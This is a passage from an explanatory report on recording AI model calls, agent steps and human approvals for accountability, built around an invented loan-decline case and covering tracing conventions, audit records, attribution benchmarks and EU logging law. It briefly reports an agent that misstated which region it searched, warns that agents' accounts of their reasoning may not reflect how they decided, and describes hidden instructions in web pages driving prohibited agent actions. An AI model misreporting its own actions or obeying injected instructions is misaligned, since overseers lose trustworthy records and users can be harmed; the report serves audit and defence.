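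The conventions also advise tools to run the upload even if sampling drops the trace. A lender that samples its traces could therefore have the prompt for application 4417 but no trace pointing to it. Adding the application number to the uploaded file would let the lender find the prompt without a trace.

OpenTelemetry's Python package has a setting that controls whether it records content on the span, in the event, in both or not at all. It records the list of retrieved documents only if the setting includes the span, so a lender that chose the event alone would lose that list. Holloran leaves the word "MESSAGE" out of the setting's name. A lender that used that version would probably get normal-looking traces without any prompts, so it should send a test application and check that the text arrives.

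### The status of the conventions in December 2026

Sources from 2026 disagree about whether these conventions are stable. Business Tech Navigator reports that OpenTelemetry has released a stable specification for recording model calls and agents. However, Wang found no official release as of 21 August, two months after the conventions moved to their own repository. On 4 December, Holloran wrote that everything in that repository was still marked "Development", which means field names can change. Part of the confusion may come from general fields, such as the server address and the error type, which OpenTelemetry marks as stable.

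Changes to field names are a particular problem for records that a lender keeps for years. According to Greptime, version 1.37 replaced separate events for each message with three combined fields and renamed the provider field. A search written for the new names would miss older records.

Tools that claim to follow the conventions also differ from one another. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, lists some tools that rename the standard fields and one that submits numbers as text. A mismatched name can make a dashboard show zeros without any error message. The lender can reduce these risks by writing the version of the conventions into each record and checking the fields in a real trace after every software update.

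## Recording outputs, tool calls and the steps of an agent

After storing the input for application 4417, the lender also needs to record the model's output. One entry is rarely enough, because software usually changes the model's answer before anyone reads it, and what happens afterwards may differ from both versions.

### Raw output, delivered output and effect

The raw output is the text exactly as the model returned it. The delivered output is what the underwriter saw after the lender's software had split, filtered or shortened that text. The effect is what changed outside the system, such as a letter sent or money moved. Invented entries for application 4417 could look like this:

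| Entry | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output | "Decline. Trading history too short: the policy requires two years." | The provider's response |
| Delivered output | "Decline: trading history too short" | The software behind the underwriter's screen |
| Effect | Decline letter posted at 15:30 | The mailing system |

The screen shows only short reasons, so the underwriter never saw the words "two years". Those words are the quickest clue to the retired policy, and only the raw output contains them. But an investigator who had only the raw output might blame the underwriter for overlooking them.

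The two versions can also contradict each other. If the software searches for the word "approve" and the model writes "I would not approve this loan", the screen may show an approval.

Recording tools may shorten the model's answer as well as its input. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include a field for why the model stopped, in which "length" means that the answer reached the token limit. The lender needs its own field for the delivered text.

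The effect of a tool call is hard to infer from the agent's side. Suppose an agent asks the lender's payment system to transfer $20,000 and the connection times out. The log contains an error, but the transfer may have gone through. The record of the effect should therefore come from the payment system and include a transfer number that links it to the tool call.

An agent's own account of its actions is weaker evidence than an independent log. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call specified Ashburn. Vispute and Kadam propose recording the agent's behaviour independently, using a wrapper around each tool server to log requests and responses, a hook to log shell commands, and a background process to log changes to files. The agent cannot alter these logs. After each session,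 a script compares them with the agent's account and calculates a score from 0 to 1. They set out how they would evaluate these scores but have not yet reported results.

### Logging reasoning that the provider hides

Many models write intermediate reasoning before they answer. Some providers return this text in full, while others return a summary, an encrypted block that only the provider can read, or nothing. The lender can log only what it receives, and it should label the text as full or summarised.

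It can also log the reasoning setting it requested and how many tokens the model spent on reasoning. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry added reasoning tokens in version 1.41. A sudden fall in reasoning tokens could have been a warning sign when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning setting of its coding tool. The count does not show what the model was reasoning about. The software vendor TrueFoundry points out that OpenTelemetry's agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning either.

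Another option is to have an agent state its reasons as it works. In the format that Vispute and Kadam propose, each step has separate fields for why the agent chose the action, what it concluded from the result, and how that changed its strategy. In their example, an agent investigating failed database connections checks that the network names resolve correctly, then finds that one machine has stopped accepting connections, and revises its plan to examine that machine. With thousands of records in the same format, a team could count how often the agent changes its plan, or how often experts disagree with it when it reports low confidence.

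These fields contain only what the agent reports about itself. Vispute and Kadam warn that the report may be a coherent story that does not reflect how the agent reached its decision. Two agents can also run the same check for different reasons. One may be working through a list, while the other has recognised an error code. Their tool calls are identical, so only the stated reasons distinguish the runs, and reviewers can't verify those reasons from the tool log.

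Reasoning text is still useful evidence because it suggests what to examine and can be checked against other records. If an agent writes that it has ruled out a network fault, the tool log will show whether it ran a network check. If the model's stated reason for declining application 4417 is the trading period, the lender can replay the application with 36 months of trading instead of 14. If most replays still end in a decline, the trading period was probably not the deciding factor.

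### An agent run as a tree of spans

Suppose the lender later replaces the single model call with an agent that prepares each application. The agent looks up the applicant's business in a public register, passes the bank statements to a sub-agent, and emails the applicant about anything missing. Its trace could look like this:

```
invoke_agent loan-preparer
├── chat advisor-2
├── execute_tool look_up_business
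├── chat advisor-2
├── invoke_agent statement-reader
│   ├── chat advisor-2
│   ├── execute_tool add_up_deposits
│   └── chat advisor-2
├── chat advisor-2
└── execute_tool send_email
```

Each line is a span, and the indented spans ran as part of the one above them. The first word is the operation in OpenTelemetry's vocabulary, where "chat" means a call to the model. The main fields are:

| Span | Identity and settings | Content |
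|---|---|---|
| Agent or sub-agent | Provider; agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model; token counts; type of error | Input and output messages, instructions, tool descriptions |
| Model call | Provider; requested and served model; sampling settings; reason for stopping; token counts | Input and output messages, instructions, tool descriptions |
| Tool call | Tool name; identifier of the call | Arguments, and the result if the call succeeded |

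As with single model calls, OpenTelemetry makes the content fields on agent spans opt-in. The lender may also see less of the tree if another company hosts the agent. The lender's own software can record the outer span, but the inner steps run on the host's servers.

The tree shows the order of the steps and which agent took them, but gives less information about why. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that deletes a file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or a retrieved document may have contained a malicious instruction to delete it, and the tool call looks the same in both cases. Li and colleagues, who propose an alternative to existing kinds of record, compared those records on six questions that a security auditor would ask, such as where a risk entered and what triggered the action. They judged that traces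 support only partial answers to all six, and that basic logs do worse.

### What happens to content between the steps

The harness is the code that runs between an agent's model calls. It moves content from one place to another as it builds the context, runs tools and manages memory. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), many serious failures happen during these moves, which ordinary traces mostly leave out.

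They distinguish four places where an agent's information can be. The working context is what the model currently receives, the session history is the full transcript of the run, persistent memory lasts from one run to the next, and the environment is everything the agent acts on. Eight kinds of transfer connect them:

| Transfer | What the harness does | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
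| Observation | Adds a tool result or web page to the context | Source, hash, and labels for trust and sensitivity |
| Context assembly | Loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories | Hashes of all of them, and which memories it admitted |
| Compaction | Replaces older turns with a summary | Instructions and identifiers kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | Saves content for later runs | Source, writer, authority of the source, and result of any check |
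| Consolidation | Merges memory entries | Source entries, their authority, and entries it revoked |
| Action | Changes something in the environment | Tool, arguments, inputs behind the action, and the approval with the number of times used |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored files, transcript, memory and server cache, and effects already committed |
| Delegation | Passes a task to a sub-agent | Task, inputs and permissions passed on, and the result returned |

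A transfer can let in unchecked content, lose information in a rewrite, or restore only part of an earlier state. Compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary, can lose a user's instructions. Suppose an underwriter tells the lender's agent not to contact the electrician's customers. Thirty steps later the context is full, and the harness writes a summary that omits the instruction. The agent then emails a customer to verify an invoice. The tree shows a valid call to the email tool and no error. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test suite on which compaction methods kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

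If the lender had stored the full context of every call, an investigator could find the missing instruction by comparing the contexts before and after the summary. A compaction record would list the missing instruction, so the investigator wouldn't need to compare the contexts.

Memory consolidation can remove the limits on how an agent may use a claim. A memory might begin as "the applicant says the income is $60,000; not yet verified" and end as "income is $60,000". Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

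Rollback can fail in a way that even a complete log of inputs would not show. To save time, a model's server stores intermediate calculations for text it has already processed in a KV cache. If the harness cancels some steps but the server keeps their calculations, the cancelled text can still influence the model. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained the text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The fault can occur only if the server session keeps its cache after the cancellation. Many commercial APIs hide the cache from customers, and the harness can then record only that it could not check for the fault.

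### One format for all eight transfers

Shah and Kathrotia propose a single type of record with six groups of fields. An invented record of the compaction in the lender's example could contain:

| Group | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Type of transfer, step, session, time, hash of the previous record | Compaction, step 31, 10:42:07 |
| Authority | Component that acted, person responsible, current permissions and approvals | Harness; underwriter 12 |
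| Inputs | Identifier, hash and labels of each piece of content | Turns 1 to 24; turn 9 untrusted |
| Outputs | The same for the result, with pointers to the full text | Summary 1; untrusted |
| Checks | Checks run, their results, and instructions still in force | Two of three instructions kept |
| Restored state | For actions and rollbacks, the snapshots and the matching server cache | Not applicable |

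The links between inputs and outputs let an investigator trace an action back to its source. Shah and Kathrotia give the example of an agent that reads a web page containing a hidden instruction. The page is so long that it triggers compaction, which drops one of the user's constraints. The agent saves some of the page to memory, and in a later session it retrieves that entry and takes a prohibited action. The harness then restores the files but not the server's cache. An investigator can start from the prohibited action and follow the records through the memory entry to the web page. They can also find the dropped constraint in the compaction record and see from the rollback record that the cache was never reset.

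Most of the checks only compare hashes or identifiers. Checking whether a summary has kept an instruction in different words requires a model. That model can make mistakes, and an attacker can target it, so Shah and Kathrotia want each record to show which checks used a model. The lender can send the records as spans through its existing tracing system.

### How well the transfer records worked in a test

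Shah and Kathrotia built a reference version in Python and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were clean, and they injected a fault into each of the other 120, with 20 runs for each of six kinds:

- hidden instructions in observed content, with a forged source
- constraints lost in compaction
- memory entries that gained authority in consolidation
- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place
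- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or received untrusted content

They compared the transfer records with standard OpenTelemetry spans and with a log of tool calls alone:

| Records | Faulty runs detected | False alarms on clean runs | Root-cause step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
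| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard spans led to the right step in 13 of the 120 faulty runs, while the full transfer records did so in 118. The spans also caused 42 false alarms because they contained no lasting record of approvals, so legitimate privileged actions looked suspicious. The checks that needed no model missed only ten runs, in which a constraint was lost when compaction paraphrased it.

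Shah and Kathrotia then removed some fields to see which mattered. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the share of root causes found fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The share was 65.0% without the approvals and cache identifiers, and 83.3% without the comparison of content before and after a rewrite.

The added delay was small. Over 20,000 calls, its median was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. Records averaged 524 bytes. These figures exclude model-based checks and storage of the full text.

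The accuracy figures are weak evidence of how often the records would explain a real failure, because the faults were synthetic and each was of a kind that the format was built to record. The ablations lost 60, 40 and 18 runs, which add up to exactly the 118 that the full records had solved, so each fault seems to have depended on one particular set of fields. Real faults may not be detectable from any of these fields. If the lender's sub-agent misread a bank statement, the records would show which later steps relied on its answer, but no hash comparison would reveal the misreading. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the system still needs testing on live agents.

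*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) provides evidence that a standard trace can reveal a failure without revealing its origin. Zhu and Pu generated 312 traces of workflows that update a record such as an order. In 216 of them, they planted a wrong reference early on, which did no visible damage until a later step used it to update the wrong record. Five language models then looked for the fault. Given only the fields with a direct OpenTelemetry equivalent, the models detected the failures almost perfectly but found the step that introduced the wrong reference at most 0.5% of the time. In 99% of cases they picked the later step where the damage appeared. With the full trace, they found the original step in 33.8% to 97.2% of faulty runs, depending on the model.

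These faults were also synthetic, and the OpenTelemetry version left out the content of the agent's decisions. When Zhu and Pu removed only that content from the full trace, all five models' scores fell to zero. A lender that opts in to recording messages and tool arguments would probably get better results than the OpenTelemetry version did.

### Finding the responsible step in ordinary logs

Results on real failures are much weaker. Researchers call this task failure attribution, and usually look for the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. An early benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best method in the original 2025 study identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. A method can identify the right agent but the wrong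 step because one agent may act many times in a run.

By October 2026, the share of failures in which a method found the exact step had risen to about half. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, mark suspicious steps, and trace their causes and consequences. In one example, an agent retrieves a correct table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooks a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gives the answer as five films instead of six. The method correctly identifies step 16 as the source of the error. Across the 184 failures in Who&When, it found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 43.5% for the seven older methods tested. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2% with a similar approach on the 126 of these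 failures that came from automatically generated systems.

Part of the difficulty is that the Who&When logs contain only the agents' outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of those failures without the inputs. Its dataset contains 220 failures from three agent systems, with complete inputs, outputs, tool logs and configurations. An agent that searched these records found the decisive step in about 17% of cases without the inputs and configuration details, 30.3% with the complete records, and 33.3% when it could also rerun parts of the task. In these tests the agent had the correct answer to the task, which a lender often would not. Without the answer, it found the step in 26.1% of cases from the complete records.

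Zhu and Pu tested their five models on 218 of the same failures. Even with the full content, the models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of cases, far below their scores on the planted faults.

Other benchmarks show a similar gap. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by injecting an error into a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). On 300 of these, Deng and colleagues reached 76.3% to 80.3%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

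Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the wording of a single step can reveal an injected error. For two of the systems in Who&When Pro, they trained a simple word-based classifier that reads each step's reasoning in isolation, and it found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while the language model GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of injected errors and 54.5% of natural ones. The natural failures mostly came from different kinds of task than the injected ones, which may explain some of the difference.

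People do not always agree on which step is responsible for a failure either. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. Some answers scored as errors in these benchmarks may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the label.

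A lender could still use such a method to decide where to start reading. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labelled error in 69% to 72% of the Who&When failures. But a model may blame a step even when the log doesn't show which one caused the failure. Zhu and Pu built pairs of runs whose failures had different origins, then removed fields until the two records were identical. They told the models to answer that the evidence was insufficient in such cases. When the records still contained much other detail, Claude Opus 5 named a single step 12.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. When told to rule out alternative origins before answering, Claude Opus 5 never named a single step, but the other two still always did.

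## Recording human approvals and overrides

In the electrician's case, the underwriter who confirmed the recommendation at 09:20 was the last person who could have stopped the wrong letter. An override is a person's decision to reject, change or stop what an AI system recommended or was doing. The lender needs records of both overrides and approvals like the underwriter's to judge whether its underwriters catch the model's mistakes.

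### What to record about each decision

Invented entries for the review of application 4417 could look like this:

| Field | Entry for application 4417 |
|---|---|
| Shown on screen | "Decline: trading history too short"; policy passages not displayed |
| Reviewer and authority | Underwriter 12; may decide loans up to $50,000 alone |
| Timing | Ready at 09:14:12; opened at 09:19:20; decided at 09:20:11 |
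| Other cases waiting | 38 |
| Choice | Confirmed |
| Reason | None given |
| Final decision | Decline; letter posted at 15:30 |
| Later outcome | Complaint after four months; decline reversed |

The lender has to record what was on the screen because an approval only covers what the person could see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about AI agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. If the log recorded only "approved", these users would look careless. Attackers could also use harmless-looking summaries to mislead reviewers, a possibility raised in Google DeepMind work cited by *The 2026 Singapore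 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The record should therefore contain both the summary and the action it described.

The log needs three times for each application: when it entered the queue, when the underwriter opened it, and when the underwriter decided. Application 4417 took six minutes, but it spent five of them in the queue, and the underwriter had it open for 51 seconds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can record the wait for a user's permission and the execution of the action as separate spans, according to Anthropic's documentation. A long wait could still mean either that the user read the prompt carefully or that the user was away.

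Reviewers may be able to change a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can ask a person to confirm an action or give the person control to change its details. If an underwriter cuts a recommended loan from $20,000 to $15,000, the lender should store both amounts and count the change as an override. If an override needs a supervisor's consent, the record should name both the reviewer and the supervisor.

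The outcome arrives months after the other entries, so the lender should add it as a new entry linked by the application number and leave the original record unchanged.

### Why acceptances belong in the log

A log of overrides alone would omit application 4417, because the underwriter's mistake was to accept the system's recommendation. A lender might still log only overrides because they are rarer and look like the exceptions worth explaining.

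A missing entry would also be ambiguous, because the underwriter may have agreed with the model, the screen may have failed to load, or a setting may have approved the case automatically. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 incident reports. In those 80, users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. The lender should log an automatic approval as a separate kind of decision, and record which setting caused it and who turned that setting on.

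Detecting a decline in reviewers' attention also requires records of acceptances. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that do not rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. Most of those reviews end in acceptance. According to the monitoring vendor OpenObserve, Claude Code's metrics count both accepted and rejected edits. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that human intervention is one of three triggers for a log entry in the draft international standard on AI logging. A lender that interpreted "intervention" narrowly would not record acceptances.

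### Tying an approval to one exact action

Suppose an underwriter approves a $20,000 transfer by the lender's agent. The software issues a single-use token, a code that the payment system accepts only once. The connection times out after the money has left, so the agent tries again. Because the approval is still recorded as valid, the software issues a new token, and the borrower receives $40,000 on a single approval for $20,000.

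*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) calls this failure semantic replay. It can also happen when an agent revises its plan, delegates a task or resumes after a crash. The paper proposes tying the user's confirmation to a canonical action, a standard description that stays the same however the agent phrases its request. For the transfer, this could be the payee, amount and application number. The software also keeps a lasting count of how many more times the approved action may run. If the agent requests the same transfer again, no uses remain, and a request for $25,000 does not match the approval.

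In tests of retries, delegation and crash recovery, single-use tokens alone let the agent obtain permission again, while a lasting count prevented this. To prevent duplicate effects, the receiving system also had to ignore repeated requests. A payment system could do this by checking whether it had already processed the same transfer number.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing the approval's identifier, the responsible person, the count and the time outside the agent's prompt. A rollback or retry can cut or replay the transcript, so an approval recorded only in the prompt may vanish or reappear. They cite a study that used a monitor to check existing agent logs against rules about sequences of actions. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. General rules flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

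### Driver overrides in automated cars

Carmakers already have to record when people take over from an automated system. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake while the driver remains available to take control. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty collection. Each car must have a data storage system that makes it possible to determine how the driver and the system interacted. The main events are:

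| Event | Reasons or details recorded |
|---|---|
| System switched on | None |
| System switched off | Driver used the off switch, steered, or pressed the accelerator or brake while holding the wheel |
| System asks the driver to take over | Planned event such as a motorway exit; unplanned event such as roadworks; driver unavailable, absent or unbelted; system failure; driver input |
| System reduces or suppresses the driver's input | None |
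| Emergency | Start and end of an emergency manoeuvre; detected collision; manoeuvre to minimise risk |
| Severe failure | Whether in the system or the vehicle |
| Lane change | Start, end or abandonment |

Each entry includes the event, the reason where one applies, the date and a time accurate to within one second. The software version at that moment must also be identifiable. If several events share a timestamp, the entries must show their order. When the storage is full, new entries may replace only the oldest ones. The data must survive a crash as severe as those in the UN's crash-test rules and remain readable without the car's main power. Manufacturers must protect the data against tampering, such as erasure.

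The regulation requires only some events to be stored. The start of an ordinary lane change, for example, needs storing only if it came shortly before certain other events, such as a collision or a driver's override. The 2023 text sets no minimum capacity, but a footnote mentions a proposal for 2,500 timestamps, intended to correspond to six months of use.

When a driver overrides the system, the log records the control they used as the reason. A driver who brakes to avoid a collision and one who brakes to enjoy the view therefore leave the same entry. A lender that copied this scheme would know who pressed "override" and when, but not whether the underwriter did so because of a retired policy or because of something they knew about the applicant, so it should also ask for a reason.

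In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for fully autonomous driving that also require data storage (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes recommendations for recording a list of timed events, along with the car's motion and sensor information around events such as collisions. The motion and sensor data could help investigators work out what a driver was reacting to.

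### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they review a plan more carefully than one command in a long series. The 97% also excludes actions that never produced a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

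Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who have reached 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. A log containing only answers to permission prompts would not record these interruptions.

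Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. It attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to users having already received enough help. A lender that counted every interruption as a caught error would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds a similar pattern in human reviews of code written by AI agents. Approvals rose over time, while reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments on individual lines. The reviewers may have learned that the code was usually good, faced a growing backlog, or fallen into a habit of approving. The paper favours habit, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. However, it cannot rule out that some of the reduced effort was rational. Reviews also took longer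 to complete, and the paper's explanation is that code waited longer in queues while reviewers spent less time actively reviewing it. Recording when reviewers opened and decided each case would have tested that explanation directly.

### Two meanings of the same override rate

Suppose the lender's model makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and underwriters override 200. The override rate is 2%. Whether the underwriters are any good depends on which 200 they chose:

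| | Most overrides hit errors | Few overrides hit errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 190 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 190 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 310 | 490 |
| Share of errors caught | 38% | 2% |
| Wrong final decisions | 320 | 680 |

The last row assumes that each override turns an approval into a decline or the reverse. Without any review, the lender would have made 500 wrong decisions, so the underwriters in the right-hand column increase the number of wrong decisions. They do no better than someone who picks 200 applications at random, which would include 10 errors on average.

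Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 2% to 1%, the model may have improved or the underwriters may have stopped reading. To tell these apart, the lender needs to know which recommendations were wrong.

Later outcomes can partly show whether a reviewer's decision was right. If an underwriter overrides an AI system's recommendation to decline a loan and the borrower repays, the override was probably justified. But if the underwriter wrongly confirms the decline, there is no repayment record to reveal the mistake, and it stays hidden unless somebody complains.

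### When a child-welfare tool displayed wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers compare people's decisions with faulty recommendations. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative data about the family. The tool scored the child's risk of being removed from home and of being reported to the hotline again, and showed workers the higher score. If the removal score reached 18, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

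For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some workers saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that workers saw with scores recalculated later. It covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, after excluding cases that the law or an open investigation had already settled.

Workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45% after the tool was introduced, but it rose from 58% to 71% among reports with a recalculated removal score of at least 18. Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake.

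The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Outcomes supported these choices. After a visit, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Workers were less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

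The study depended on the county having kept the displayed scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the correct scores from the administrative data but could not reproduce the fault. If the county had stored only the corrected scores, a worker who sensibly ignored a faulty 19 would have appeared to be following a correct 12. A copy of the inputs from the time would also have helped, because some differences between the two scores came from changes in a family's information since the call, not from the fault.

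The recalculated score is still a prediction, and a worker may have good reason to depart from it. The outcomes cover only the families that the county investigated. The workers also had some advantages that other reviewers may lack. They could hear the call and look up the original records, and many had learned to decide without a score, whereas the lender's underwriter saw a five-word summary.

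### Second reviews and planted errors

A second review can cover cases without a known outcome. The lender could have another underwriter assess an application under the current policy, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. If underwriters reviewed all 200 overrides and a random 1,000 of the 9,800 acceptances, they would expect to find about 32 wrong acceptances in the better case from the table and 50 in the worse. The lender can scale these up to about 310 and 490 for all 9,800 acceptances and use them to calculate the share of errors caught. The sample count would typically vary by about six or seven by chance.

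This works only if the second reviewers are right. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who judged the risk of 125 actions by AI agents agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). Underwriters with a written policy may agree more often, but the lender should still send disputed cases to a third person.

Planted errors avoid this problem because the lender knows the right answer in advance. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for automatic checks in place of most prompts. Even so, the drop in refusals within sessions suggests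 that answering many requests itself weakens review.

The lender could similarly insert 100 wrong recommendations for fictional applicants. Underwriters like those in the left-hand column of the table would catch about 38, and those in the right-hand column about two. The test recommendations should include different kinds of mistake, since someone who notices every wrong figure may still miss an outdated policy. The lender also has to label them in the log so that it can exclude them from its lending statistics, and block any letters or payments they would trigger.

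### The objection that the log watches the staff

Records that can show whether reviewers are paying attention also track employees at work. According to Anthropic's documentation, some of its exported usage events include the user's account identifier and email address as standard fields. A manager with similar data could see how many seconds each underwriter spent on each applicant, and staff might reasonably object.

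The log could also change the decisions it records. If overriding the model requires a written explanation and accepting takes only a click, a busy underwriter has a reason to accept. That reason is stronger if managers blame underwriters for bad overrides but blame the model for bad acceptances. If managers reward long reading times, underwriters can leave applications open while doing something else.

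Being answerable for a decision can also improve it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability made people less likely to follow automated advice when other evidence contradicted it. The Allegheny workers declined to investigate a third of the cases marked as mandatory, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. But the study did not measure how many more refusals this requirement discouraged, and holding workers accountable for a decision is different from timing every second of their work.

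The lender can reduce the distortion by making overriding and accepting equally easy. It could offer a short list of reasons for overrides and also require a reason for a random sample of acceptances. It could replace names with codes that only investigators can reverse, and report reading times by team. The rules for automated cars offer a precedent. In 2022, a UN working party agreed that the stored data was mainly for monitoring safety and establishing when the system was in control, with liability a possible secondary use, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Regulation 157 also allows for national laws that require dates and identifying details to be removed when somebody retrieves the data alongside the car's crash recorder.

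Managers would gain little from ranking underwriters by override rate. Someone who reviews 50 applications a day and overrides 2% makes one override a day on average, so a colleague who makes three may just have had an unusual day. Even a stable difference over a year wouldn't show which of them caught more errors. Signs of fatigue across a team are more useful, because the lender can act on them without blaming anyone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI.

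A full record can also protect the underwriter. Spending only 51 seconds on application 4417 might look careless, but the record also shows that 38 other applications were waiting and that the screen did not display the policy passages.

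## Compliance logs and what the law requires

The lender has its own reasons to record what its system recommended and what its underwriters did, and EU law will soon require some of these records too. The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. The Act also covers companies based elsewhere if their systems' output is used in the EU, so an American lender that accepted applications from France would have to comply.

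The logging duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit or hiring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late.

A system already in service on the relevant date stays outside these rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the lender launched its system in 2026, it may have to show that the system's design has not changed significantly since December 2027. The version numbers and hashes in its configuration records would be good evidence.

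### Who has to keep the logs

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains these main duties on records:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Describe in the instructions, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs |
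| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months; monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a risk |

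The retention period for logs must be at least six months and suit the system's purpose, though other laws, particularly those on data protection, can change it. Banks and other institutions with governance duties under EU financial law must keep the logs with the documents that law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

The electrician complained after four months, when the logs would still exist. Someone who complained in the seventh month might find that the lender had already deleted them. The technical documentation would remain, so an investigator could learn how the system was supposed to work but not what it did with that person's application.

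The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The lender combined another company's general-purpose model with its own instructions and search index, so it would probably count as the loan system's provider as well as its deployer, and would have to build the logging itself. The Act requires the lender and the model's supplier to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access the lender needs to comply.

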